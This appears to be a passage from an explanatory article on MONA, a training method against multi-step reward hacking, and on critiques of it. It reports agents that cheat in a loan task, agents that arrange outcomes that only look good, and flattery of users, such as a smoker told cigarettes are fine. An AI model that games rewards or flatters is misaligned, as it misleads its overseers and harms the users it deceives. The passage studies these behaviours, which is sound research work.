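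Others object to what these methods give up or doubt that they help much. Richard Ngo argued against myopic training in 2020, and Farquhar and colleagues credit Ngo with the point that a model can learn to pursue goals across steps even if training never rewards it for doing so. In 2025, Liang and colleagues proposed reducing flattery by showing raters the simulated outcome of an answer, the kind of information that MONA withholds. Showing raters the outcome would help in the case of the smoker who likes being told that cigarettes are fine, since the harm comes later. But it would also reward an agent for arranging outcomes that only look good, as happened in the loan task.

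The disagreement is partly about how much useful behaviour the methods sacrifice, which the experiments don't measure. MONA gave up about 30 points of accuracy in the loan task, but that accuracy was unwanted. The researchers chose all three environments because ordinary training leads to cheating in them, so the results don't show how much MONA would lose on tasks where the reward is sound. In the discussion of a post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, also titled *MONA*, one of the team agreed that tests on such tasks would be valuable but said that the core group had moved on to other work.

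How much performance is lost also depends on where the benefit comes from. A news site can still plan for loyal readers without getting credit for changing their tastes, but a tutor needs credit for changing what the pupil knows, because that is its job. With MONA, the tutor could keep planning, but only as well as the overseer can foresee what the pupil will need.
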